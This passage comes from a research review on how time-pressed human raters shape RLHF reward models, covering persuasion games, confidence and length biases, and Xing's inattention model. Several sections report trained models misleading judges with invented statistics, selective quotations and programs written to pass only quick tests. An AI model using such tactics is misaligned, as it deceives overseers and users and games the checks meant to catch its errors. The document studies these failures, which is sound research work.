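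In their first example, a request has two aspects, each with a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The request deserves approval if the two values add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both values, but the listener can check only one. For a rater, the values could be the strengths of two claims that support an answer.

If the rater ignores what the answer says and always checks the first claim, her best rule is to approve when that claim's value is at least one half, and her verdict is wrong 25% of the time. If she instead checks whichever claim the answer points to and approves when its value is at least two thirds, she is wrong 17% of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. A self-interested speaker can therefore help a listener who has very little time, provided that the listener checks what the speaker points to and sets a high standard.

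The rater still wrongly rejects 6% of answers, in which both claims are fairly good but neither is excellent, and wrongly approves 11%, in which one claim is strong and the other weak. She rejects an answer whose claims have values of 0.45 and 0.45, but approves one with 0.7 and 0.2, which has the same total. A model that could shift effort between its claims would therefore gain by strengthening one at the expense of the other. Training would then favour one impressive, checkable claim over support that is sound throughout.

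So far both claims have taken equally long to check. Suppose instead that the first takes ten seconds and the second takes five minutes. A hurried rater can check only the first, whatever the answer suggests, so her error rate goes back up to 25%. The second claim can now be false without affecting her verdict. In this setting, hurry does reward claims that are quick to check, and it removes the reward for slower evidence.

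Hurry can also make a rater's checks predictable. In another example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a request has three aspects, each true or false, and deserves approval if at least two are true. All eight combinations are equally likely. If the speaker can predict which aspect the listener will check, the listener's best rule gives the wrong verdict 25% of the time. If she asks the speaker to name two true aspects and checks one at random, her error rate falls to 19%. But a rater can choose at random only among checks she has time for. If she has time to look up only dates, a model can learn to get its dates right and be careless about the rest.

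In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play both sender and receiver in a related game. The sender described something like a job applicant or a used car, and the receiver tried to work out the truth with a limited number of checks. In the larger version, the description had 24 attributes, half of them checkable, and the receiver's limit ranged from three to eight checks. The sender incurred a penalty if a check exposed a lie. On the study's weighted scale, Grok 4.1 Fast distorted checkable attributes by 0.09 and uncheckable ones by 0.41.

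Mahmud and colleagues then changed what one receiver could verify. When it could verify nothing, the sender made far more false and exaggerated claims. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. These senders followed instructions and had not been trained on the receivers' verdicts, and the receivers were models under no time pressure. Still, the results suggest that checking improves the claims that are checked but shifts the problems to unchecked claims or omissions. An answer full of accurate, quickly checkable facts may therefore be misleading.

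A model may also change its answer to one that is easier to defend. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik study an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who may reject them all. When the decision-maker finds rejecting them all moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better once recommended, even if another project would be better for both people. By analogy, a model might suggest a familiar method because the better one takes too long to justify.

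### Confidence without consequences

Taking confidence as a sign of accuracy is often sensible. Thomas and McFadyen proposed a formal model of this "confidence heuristic" in 1995. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that the heuristic depends on the speaker and listener wanting the same outcome, and on people expressing confidence in proportion to how sure they are. If both conditions hold, following the more confident person is a quick way to use the better information. Neither holds for a used-car dealer, and Pulford and colleagues don't expect a customer to find the dealer's confidence persuasive.

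Pulford and colleagues gave one member of each pair strong evidence and the other weak evidence. Pairs agreed on the option with the stronger evidence about 86% of the time when judging the sizes of shapes, but 61% of the time when matching faces. The researchers suggest that people rely more on confidence when reasons are hard to put into words, as they are for sizes. A rater with no time to read the reasons may be in a similar position. The gap between the two tasks may have other causes, though, since the face task was harder and had nine options, while the shape task had two.

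A model trained for approval is more like the car dealer than a partner with shared interests, but a rater may not treat it that way. Even with people, listeners can trust confidence too much. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments. Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, reported that the advisers judged 24 fictional stocks and that people credited the more confident one with more correct judgments even when this was false.

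Whether confidence stays informative depends on what happens after an error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had 377 people estimate strangers' weights from photographs with an adviser's help. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong. The table shows how far people moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, where 1 means they adopted it completely.

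| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When feedback was free, the difference in the first row wasn't statistically significant, and people mainly followed whichever adviser was accurate. Without feedback, they followed the confident adviser, whether right or wrong. When people had to buy feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one, so an adviser's confidence made people less likely to check whether it was justified.

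Raters usually get no feedback on whether the answers they judged were right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and sounds sure in 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A confident answer is then right 88% of the time, so raters have good reason to prefer it. But training on that preference rewards the model for sounding sure in every answer. Once every answer sounds sure, a confident answer is right only 70% of the time.

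Raters could discourage misplaced confidence by catching errors. Say a confident tone raises a wrong answer's chance of approval by 10 percentage points if the rater misses the error and lowers it by 30 if she finds it. Confidence then helps a wrong answer on average only if she finds the error less than a quarter of the time. The rater in the second section, who could look up one claim in twenty, had a 5% chance of finding a single false one. At that rate, the drop in approval when she finds the error would have to be 19 times the gain when she misses it to cancel out the advantage. In the study by Sah and colleagues, people who received free feedback did rate confident advisers who were wrong as less credible than hesitant ones who were wrong. But confidence had no significant effect on how far they followed the advice, so the loss of credibility may not affect the choices used in training.

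Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, find that reflective thinkers, even without feedback, see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappears when the situation is highly certain. Hurry might weaken this tendency by making raters less reflective, but that is a guess.

### Detail that nobody checks

The most serious objection to the hypothesis is that raters may reward detail they never check. Bloedel and Segal show that a sender seeking approval does best with detailed messages, which suggests this, though their receiver does read some of what she is sent. A large set of experiments on political persuasion gives more direct evidence.

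Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were better than people, including elite debaters, at changing opinions on policy. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters.

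The number of fact-checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People seemed largely unable to notice inaccuracy, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had made things up. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which with 37 claims leaves about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply.

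This counts against the idea that people prefer brevity when they can't check much. It also complicates the claim about confidence. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than people did, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce their advantage. The evidence is indirect. Nobody randomly assigned how much time readers had, the limits on the AI changed length and speed together, and changing someone's opinion differs from winning a comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell whether people weighed each claim, found one that suited them, or took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

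If the last of these explanations is right, a hurried rater is behaving reasonably. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and that 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones include detailed working. An answer with working is then right 71% of the time, and an answer without it 38% of the time. The rater can therefore treat the presence of working as evidence that an answer is right, even if she doesn't have time to read it.

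Working is somewhat hard for people to fake, because someone who got the answer wrong may struggle to make it convincing. A language model can write plausible working for a wrong answer with little extra effort. As training makes working more common in wrong answers, it becomes a less useful cue, and once every answer includes it, raters can't use its presence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

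The claim about verifiable detail therefore needs to be narrower. Hurry weakens the reward for getting details right, but it may not weaken the reward for including them, and may even increase it. A developer who counts citations or steps could see the number rise while fewer of them support the answer.

### Predictions

The receiver models make different predictions about how raters' rewards change when they have less time or when attention takes more effort. A rater who follows a single cue at every time limit doesn't respond to hurry, so the last row shows what she rewards however much time she has.

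| Receiver model | Shorter justifications | More confident tone | Claims checkable in seconds | Verifiable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | No direct effect, since the price depends on what the text reveals | Rewarded more, if tone affects her default | Rewarded more, if subtle flaws take more effort to find | Rewarded more if reading is the main cost, less if checking is |
| Capacity limit | No effect if she can pick out what matters; otherwise padding helps wrong answers | Rewarded more on points she has no room to check | Rewarded more | No reward for correctness beyond the limit |
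| All-or-nothing effort | Rewarded in right answers, if brevity gets them read | Rewarded more by raters who stop reading | Rewarded only if the check is still worth making | No reward for correctness once she stops reading |
| Accumulated evidence | Right answers gain from brevity, wrong ones from length | Rewarded more, because a head start counts for more | Rewarded more | Correctness rewarded less as checking time shrinks |
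| Single cue | Rewarded only if brevity is her cue | Rewarded only if tone is her cue | No reward for being true | Amount may be rewarded, correctness never |

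## What do experiments show about hurried judges?

Each of the four claims about hurry predicts what raters will reward when they have less time. The direct way to test these claims is to give similar people different amounts of time. Most of the relevant studies gave everyone the same time limit or recorded people's choices with no limit. They can show which errors hurried judges miss and which features people like, but they can't separate the effect of hurry from whatever else makes judging hard.

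### Changing the time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that varied time pressure. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens, and had to work out the right medicine from each alien's symptoms and a set of rules. Some saw an AI's recommendation before deciding, some saw it only after making a first choice, some had no help, and some got a random mixture. Each recommendation came with a short explanation, which was an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine. The main measure was overreliance, or following the AI's advice when it is wrong.

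In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure. The pressure came from two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle. Under pressure, people overrelied on advice they saw first more than on the other kinds of help, and they decided faster with it. Without pressure, this difference didn't appear.

A rater is in much the same position as the people who saw the advice first, because she reads the model's answer before working out her own, if she works one out at all. The result therefore suggests that raters are more likely to approve wrong answers when they are hurried. Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the first suggestion they see and adjust away from it with effort, stopping sooner when time is short. The head start in the drift-diffusion model has the same effect.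 But a rater comparing two answers that disagree has two anchors, so the effect may be weaker for her than for someone judging a single answer.

The smaller experiment, with 159 participants, had mixed results. Each person worked through four five-minute blocks, with a timer in alternate blocks. People changed their behaviour when they first faced a timer, but afterwards they behaved much the same with or without one. They may have formed a routine under pressure and kept it. If so, lifting a rater's deadline for one batch of work wouldn't immediately make her careful. But practice and tiredness could also produce this pattern.

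In both experiments, people who overrelied on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second half too, and they were faster on average. In the larger experiment, among people who got a mixture of help, only those who overrelied less did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. A time limit may therefore matter a great deal for some raters and very little for others.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Swaroop and colleagues cite one by Rastogi and others, in which giving people more time for a task reduced anchoring. In another, by Cao and others, people made a first choice before seeing the AI's advice. Time pressure sometimes made them rely on the advice more and sometimes less, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

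Effort, like a deadline, can discourage checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) examines how much work it takes to check an explanation. Earlier experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. The paper argues that checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photo of food, and the AI explained its answer with estimates for each ingredient, which were no easier to judge. The paper presents evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, which supports one premise of the claim about checkable statements, that people use a check when it saves them work. It doesn't show how a deadline affects their use of those checks.

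### Judging under a fixed limit

In the experiment from the first section, Wen and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The experiment is still useful because they measured how well people with a time limit judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained.

For the question-answering task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a passage was right. They saw the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 238 words a minute, reading one would take about 16 minutes, so a judge could read less than a fifth of it. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote.

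| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers that judges accepted | Judges' verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval by evaluators with no time limit | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted votes on LMArena | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

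Judges who read nothing and guessed between the two answers would be wrong half of the time. In the first row, judges who read the trained model's arguments did worse than that.

The judges made an effort. Those judging passages earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and on average they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. They seem to have stopped because of the time limit, not because more reading wasn't worth the effort. Those assessing programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

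More time might well have helped the judges. Groups of three to five people produced the dataset's answer key without a time limit, so careful readers can answer these questions. But those groups hadn't first seen a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Because the judges' time limit never varied, we can't tell from the experiment how many of their errors were due to hurry.

It does show that a model can become misleading without hurried labels. In the first row, the reward model learned from evaluators who were told to do their best and had no time limit. Training on its scores still raised judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 24 percentage points, almost the same increase as from training on LMArena votes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled judges far less often when it was wrong. The cause was therefore a reward that wrong answers could earn,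 which can come from careful people as well as from a short time limit.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) set a much tighter limit in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution to a school maths problem was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The judges made nearly 16,000 judgments. One sample task contains about 240 words, which would take a minute to read at an ordinary pace. The researchers warned judges that they might not have time to read everything and told them to make their best guess.

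OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also kept the time limit constant and varied the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to reach the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Judges became slower and made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

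That training did not use raters' approval, so a model can become hard to check simply because nothing rewards it for being easy to follow. If raters reward only what they can take in at a glance, the rest of a justification may become hard to check for the same reason.

Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded a model for convincing a much smaller model. Judges could then more easily tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tries to avoid that loss by having a second model rewrite the finished solution to make it easier to check.

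An earlier pilot by Kirchner and colleagues gave ten judges a minute instead of 45 seconds. Comparing the two rounds doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit, because the pilot also used different solutions. The pilot judges saw them in a fixed order over a month, so they may have learned or tired as they went.

### Do people prefer shorter answers?

If hurried raters hold unread text against an answer, shorter answers should win. Votes on public comparison sites point the other way.

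LMSYS's *Does style matter?* analysed votes on LMArena in 2024, when the site was called Chatbot Arena and LMSYS, a research group, ran it. The method adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(voter picks A over B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γz)

Here z is a difference in style, such as length, and γ measures how much it sways voters. The added term plays the same role as the default, η, in the choice rule. For length, LMSYS divided the difference by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for more when both answers are short. The γ for length was 0.249. For lists, headers and bold text it was between 0.019 and 0.031, so length had roughly 8 to 13 times as much influence as each of them. Adjusting for style moved one small model, Grok-2-mini, from 6th place to 18th.

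Newer data also show people favoring longer answers. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application occasionally compared two answers mid-conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (Some comparisons ended in ties.) Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words, or six minutes of reading. Probably few people read all of the extra text before choosing, though Scale AI didn't measure this.

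People also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. If that is right, even a delay can act as a surface cue. By contrast, Caoui (introduced below) thinks slowness explains why voters on LMArena like reasoning models less than their test scores would predict. Scale AI measured response times, which the LMArena dataset doesn't record.

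Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed about 85,000 LMArena votes from 2024 and 2025, allowing tastes to vary between voters and between prompts. Longer answers had an advantage in every topic, including coding and casual conversation. The estimates imply that an answer about 1,200 tokens longer than an otherwise similar rival wins roughly 64% of the time on a typical prompt, and that about a quarter of voters prefer the shorter answer.

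These results are strong evidence against the idea that people generally reward brevity. They don't show whether being hurried makes people favor shorter answers, because none of these datasets compares hurried voters with patient ones. Hurried voters could like length less than patient voters do and still prefer longer answers overall. Longer answers also tend to contain more, and LMSYS and Caoui both warn that length may partly stand in for quality, such as completeness.

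Yang and colleagues got closer to separating length from quality by changing the length of some documents. They had instructed an AI model to write each legal document at one of three quality levels. The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a preference for quality was almost impossible to distinguish from a preference for length. For 300 of these pairs, they then kept the excellent document, replaced the weaker one with a new version longer than the excellent one, and invited 12 of the lawyers back to judge the pairs again. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000.

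| Excellent document against | Wins when it was longer | Wins when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate document | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good document | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Either | 70.3% | 43.7% |

If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent documents would win 57% of comparisons at equal length. Length would then account for about two thirds of their original advantage over 50%.

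The same overall figures would arise if lawyers simply picked the longer document in 27% of comparisons and chose the excellent one 60% of the time in the rest. Length would then replace judgment in some comparisons rather than biasing it in all of them. This reading fits another result from the original comparisons, in which the better document won 64% of the time when it was only slightly longer and 66% when it was much longer, with no significant trend in between. The lawyers seem to have responded more to which document was longer, which a person can see without reading, than to how much longer it was.

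The experiment included only twelve lawyers, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall drop runs from 11 to 41 percentage points. The new versions may also have contained useful analysis that the old ones lacked, in which case some of the change reflects good judgment. The lawyers had already seen the excellent document once, so they may have favored the rival because it was new to them.

Time didn't vary here either, and the lawyers had no strict deadline. A preference for length can therefore arise without a tight deadline, and it may persist after a deadline is removed.

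### Do people prefer confident answers?

In Caoui's data, a language model also classified the tone of the answers as assertive, tentative or neutral. Assertive answers used directive language such as "You should do X", while tentative ones contained qualifiers, disclaimers or admissions of not knowing.

Voters disliked tentative answers on every topic. The estimates imply that a tentative answer beats an otherwise similar neutral one about 45% of the time. An assertive answer also does slightly worse than a neutral one, winning about 49% of the time. The AI systems that out-argued human debaters in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had a similarly neutral style.

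A model trained on such votes would learn to state claims without caveats. This is still an honesty problem, because omitting an accurate warning can mislead a reader as much as adding a false assurance.

Tone may not fully explain the penalty for hedging. A model that can partly predict its own errors may hedge more in its weaker answers, and voters may be reacting to the weakness. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same content with and without the hedges. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking and others as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive. This seems to conflict with Caoui's small penalty for assertiveness. Assertiveness may help mainly when the reader doesn't notice the flaw, whereas Caoui's estimate averages over good and bad answers.

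Answers on LMArena have changed in the direction that votes reward. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, their average length rose from 563 to 995 tokens. The share of tentative answers fell from 16% to 14%, while the share of assertive answers rose from 42% to 48%. The models and the mix of questions also changed, so votes alone can't explain the shift. The rise in assertive answers also conflicts slightly with Caoui's estimates, which suggests that something besides these votes is affecting tone.

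### Quick checks and unread detail

The programming task in the study by Wen and colleagues most clearly shows what happens when a model learns to pass quick checks. In a pilot, judges wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, and kept them simple. Wen and colleagues therefore used the two simplest tests in the dataset as a stand-in for human approval, and rewarded the model when its program passed them. Whether a program passed these two tests predicted the judges' verdicts better than whether it was correct.

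After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. In one pair of incorrect programs, the judge's tests revealed errors in the untrained model's version but not in the trained model's, even though the untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the dataset's full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%.

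The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as code that tries to read past the end of a list. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which break a program into named steps. Judges who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the model had learned to pass.

This supports the claim that quick checks shape what a model learns, and it illustrates the risk, since the errors moved to places the checks didn't reach. However, the researchers chose the two-test reward, so the experiment shows only what happens once approval depends on quick checks. The pilot suggests that people with ten minutes do rely on such checks, but it is still unknown whether people with an hour would write better tests.

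In the question-answering task, the model made up evidence for its answers both before and after training. The untrained model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, so judges saw through it, but the trained model's was more convincing. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively. This is especially hard to catch in three minutes, because a judge who looks up the quotation will find it, and she has to read the surrounding text to discover that it misleads.

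The model's arguments also became more consistent with training. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a contradiction that a judge could spot without opening the passage. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more coherent, and their flaws were subtle errors about cause and effect.

These examples fit the narrower version of the claim about detail, since the judges gave credit for evidence without establishing that it was sound. They show that the tactics work on hurried judges, but Wen and colleagues don't report how common each tactic was, so the examples don't show which contributed most to the rise in accepted errors.

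### Retraining on hurried labels

The full hypothesis is that a time limit affects raters' choices, which in turn affect a model's behaviour. None of the experiments described here varies the time limit and then trains a model on the resulting labels.

| Study | Time limit | Did the limit vary? | Did a model train on these judges' choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Timers or none | Yes | No |
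| Wen and colleagues | 3 or 10 minutes, depending on the task | No | No, the rewards had other sources |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 45 seconds | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Suggested maximum of 20 minutes | No | No |
| LMSYS, Scale AI and Caoui | None described | No | No |

The first half of the missing experiment would take fairly little rating time. Suppose researchers randomly give some raters two minutes per comparison and others five, to learn whether hurry changes how often people choose the longer answer. If the true rates were 58% and 64%, about 1,000 comparisons in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those comparisons would take less than 120 hours, compared with the 150 hours of human work in the study by Wen and colleagues. The researchers would need more comparisons if each rater judged many pairs, because one person's choices tend to resemble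 each other.

To test the effects of confidence and detail, the researchers would also have to control the answers. They could show different raters the same answer with and without its hedges, or with a true and a false version of the same citation. A rater who rewards the presence of a citation but not its accuracy would choose the true and false versions equally often. If the gap between how often raters choose each of these versions grows with the time limit, raters are using the extra time to check.

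In the second half, researchers would train one reward model on each group's labels, then use each reward model to train a language model. People with no time limit would then judge both language models' answers. This step is necessary because a difference between the two sets of labels might shrink or grow in training.

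## What does a reward model learn from hurried labels?

A reward model trains on which answer the rater chose, with no record of how closely the rater read. If raters pick each of two answers half the time, the model learns to score them equally. Xing points out that the two answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better but finding out why takes more work than the raters did.

In Xing's model, the log odds that raters pick A over B are

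ℓ = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the true difference in quality, as a rater would judge it after considering everything relevant. The default, η, and the attention multiplier, β, come from the rational inattention choice rule, but β can now vary between comparisons. It is high when a garbled answer is compared with a fluent one, and low when both are fluent but one cites the wrong source.

When η is zero, the better answer gets 52% of the votes if the true difference is 0.1 and β is 1, or if the true difference is 4 and β is 0.025. The Bradley–Terry fit estimates a difference of 0.1 in both cases. Xing considers this most dangerous for safety, because a rater can miss that an answer is subtly misleading or that a plan has a long-run risk.

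If time pressure reduced β by the same factor in every comparison, the gaps between scores would shrink by that factor, but their order would stay the same. The order can change when β falls more in some comparisons than in others, which a fixed timer can cause. Five minutes leaves a rater some time to check two 250-word answers after reading them, but none to check two 600-word answers.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

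Xing gives an example with three answers to one prompt. Their true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and there are no defaults. To make it concrete, suppose B and C have the same layout, so a step missing from C is easy to spot when they are side by side. A is organised differently, so comparing it with either of the others takes a lot of reading.

| Comparison | True difference | β | Log odds for the better answer | Raters who pick the better answer |
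|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right every time. Now fit one score to each answer. Xing writes the three log odds as ε, ε and 5ε, where ε is a small number (0.4 in the table). Set C's score to 0 and call the other two x for A and y for B. If raters judge each pair equally often and ε is small, the best fit makes this sum as small as possible:

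(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, which gives the second-best answer the highest score.

The result also holds without the approximation. With ε at 0.4, the exact scores are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 53% of the time, although raters preferred A 60% of the time. A language model trained on these scores would move towards B.

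B gets its score from its large win over C, the comparison raters judged most accurately. A would come first without that comparison, or if raters compared A with B one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on which pairs a developer happens to collect.

There is a test for this problem. If each answer has a single score, the differences around any loop must cancel:

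(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Xing proves that scores can exactly fit the log odds if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop. In the example, they add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. The sum would be zero if raters had picked A over C 92% of the time.

A reward model can pass this test and still have the wrong scores. Suppose a tidy layout adds 0.5 to an answer's log odds in every comparison. The loops still cancel, and the reward model learns βR + 0.5 for tidy answers, where R is the true reward. A tidy layout then makes up for a quality gap of 0.5 when β is 1, and a gap of 2 when β is 0.25. Equally hurried raters can therefore produce a consistent reward model in which layout counts for four times as much relative to quality.

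### What more labels can and can't fix

Suppose raters split 60–40 in favour of A, which is log odds of 0.4. All of these explanations fit:

| True difference (A minus B) | β | η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | Any | 0.4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

In the last row, B is the better answer. Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. For any set of true rewards and any set of attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the raters' choices exactly. More labels, a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior can't resolve the ambiguity, because the choices don't contain the missing information. Even if a developer knew that every default was zero, any scores that agreed with each majority would still fit, given suitable values of β.

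Labels are also expensive when β is low, even if a developer knows its value. Suppose there is no default and the developer wants to know which of two answers is better, with at most a probability α of getting it wrong. If the true difference is δ, the number of labels must be at least

n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

A difference of 2 with an error rate of 5% requires at least 81 labels when β is 0.1 and at least 324 when β is 0.05. A simple majority vote would need about 270 and 1,080. When β is zero, no number of labels is enough. But large-scale training typically uses each comparison only once, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*. A reward model can pool what it learns from similar comparisons, but this helps little if raters missed the same kind of flaw in all of them.

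Low attention also undermines the common rule of thumb that the best comparisons to label are those that split raters evenly. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label gives the most information about the difference between two answers when raters are evenly split. In Xing's model, that information is at most proportional to β², so raters may also split evenly on a comparison where a label gives almost no information. A developer who seeks out even splits could spend much of the labeling budget on differences that raters miss, without uncovering them.

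### Loops in real votes

Xing searched public votes from LMArena for loops that don't cancel. The items are whole models rather than single answers. After leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could fit made up 4.2% of their sum of squares.

Chance alone produces some of this. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which each model had a single score, and the share averaged 2.5%. It reached 4.2% in fewer than one simulation in a hundred (p = 0.008). The excess was still significant with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair, but weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models.

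The effect is small, since single scores still account for almost 96% of the pattern. Xing acknowledges that it could have other causes, because the votes pool many prompts and many people. If visitors who compared one pair of models mostly asked about code, and visitors who compared another pair mostly asked for poems, the loops could fail to cancel even if everyone read every word. So although the votes are good evidence that no single score per model fits, they only weakly support uneven attention as the reason.

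Running the same test on answers would be more useful, because a reward model scores answers. The test would require many labels on each of at least three answers to the same prompt, and developers rarely collect such labels.

### Errors that raters share

Adding raters cancels errors that point in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the effect of errors that point the same way. Let f be the fraction of labels that raters give in some altered state, such as stress, and let δ now be how much that state changes their chance of picking a certain kind of answer. The chance of that pick across all labels then changes by f × δ.

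Suppose raters would normally pick such an answer 50% of the time, strained raters pick it 65% of the time, and a fifth of the labels come from strained raters. Overall, the answer is picked 53% of the time, regardless of the number of raters. A reward model that fits this rate scores that kind of answer 0.12 higher. Further training can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

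Shared conditions also make raters' verdicts resemble each other, which is a separate problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the verdicts of raters in the same group. Those 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones, so the standard error of a 50% share rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2. The correlation doesn't cause a shift in the verdicts, but it would make a shift of 3 points much harder to detect.

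Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strained raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They present their account as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and their numbers are illustrative. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers, and nobody has directly measured how strongly raters' verdicts correlate.

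The arithmetic applies to any condition that raters share, and a timer is a simpler candidate than distress. If a client imposes the same timer on every rater, f is 1 and the whole shift reaches the reward model. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the shift, because raters who make the same error still agree.

### Can response times fill the gap?

Platforms can record how long each choice takes at almost no cost. In the drift-diffusion model, where a rater accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier, stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Response times can therefore show how strong a preference is even when the rater almost always makes the same choice. With the barrier at 5 and evidence favoring the better answer by an average of 0.4 per second, a rater picks that answer 98% of the time, after 12 seconds on average. At 0.8 per second, she picks it more than 99.9%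 of the time, after about 6 seconds. Over 50 verdicts, she would pick the better answer only about one more time in the second case, but her average time would be half as long.

Xing checked this on data from Tavares and others, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference is known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is still very little per choice. Average response times fell as the difference grew, from 2.2 seconds when neither bar was closer to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference.

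The same data contain rough counterparts of β and η. The most sensitive participant responded to a given difference six times as strongly as the least sensitive. Each extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about the same as the rise from a full step in quality. People may have looked longer at a bar because they were already leaning towards it, so this association doesn't establish that looking longer caused them to choose it.

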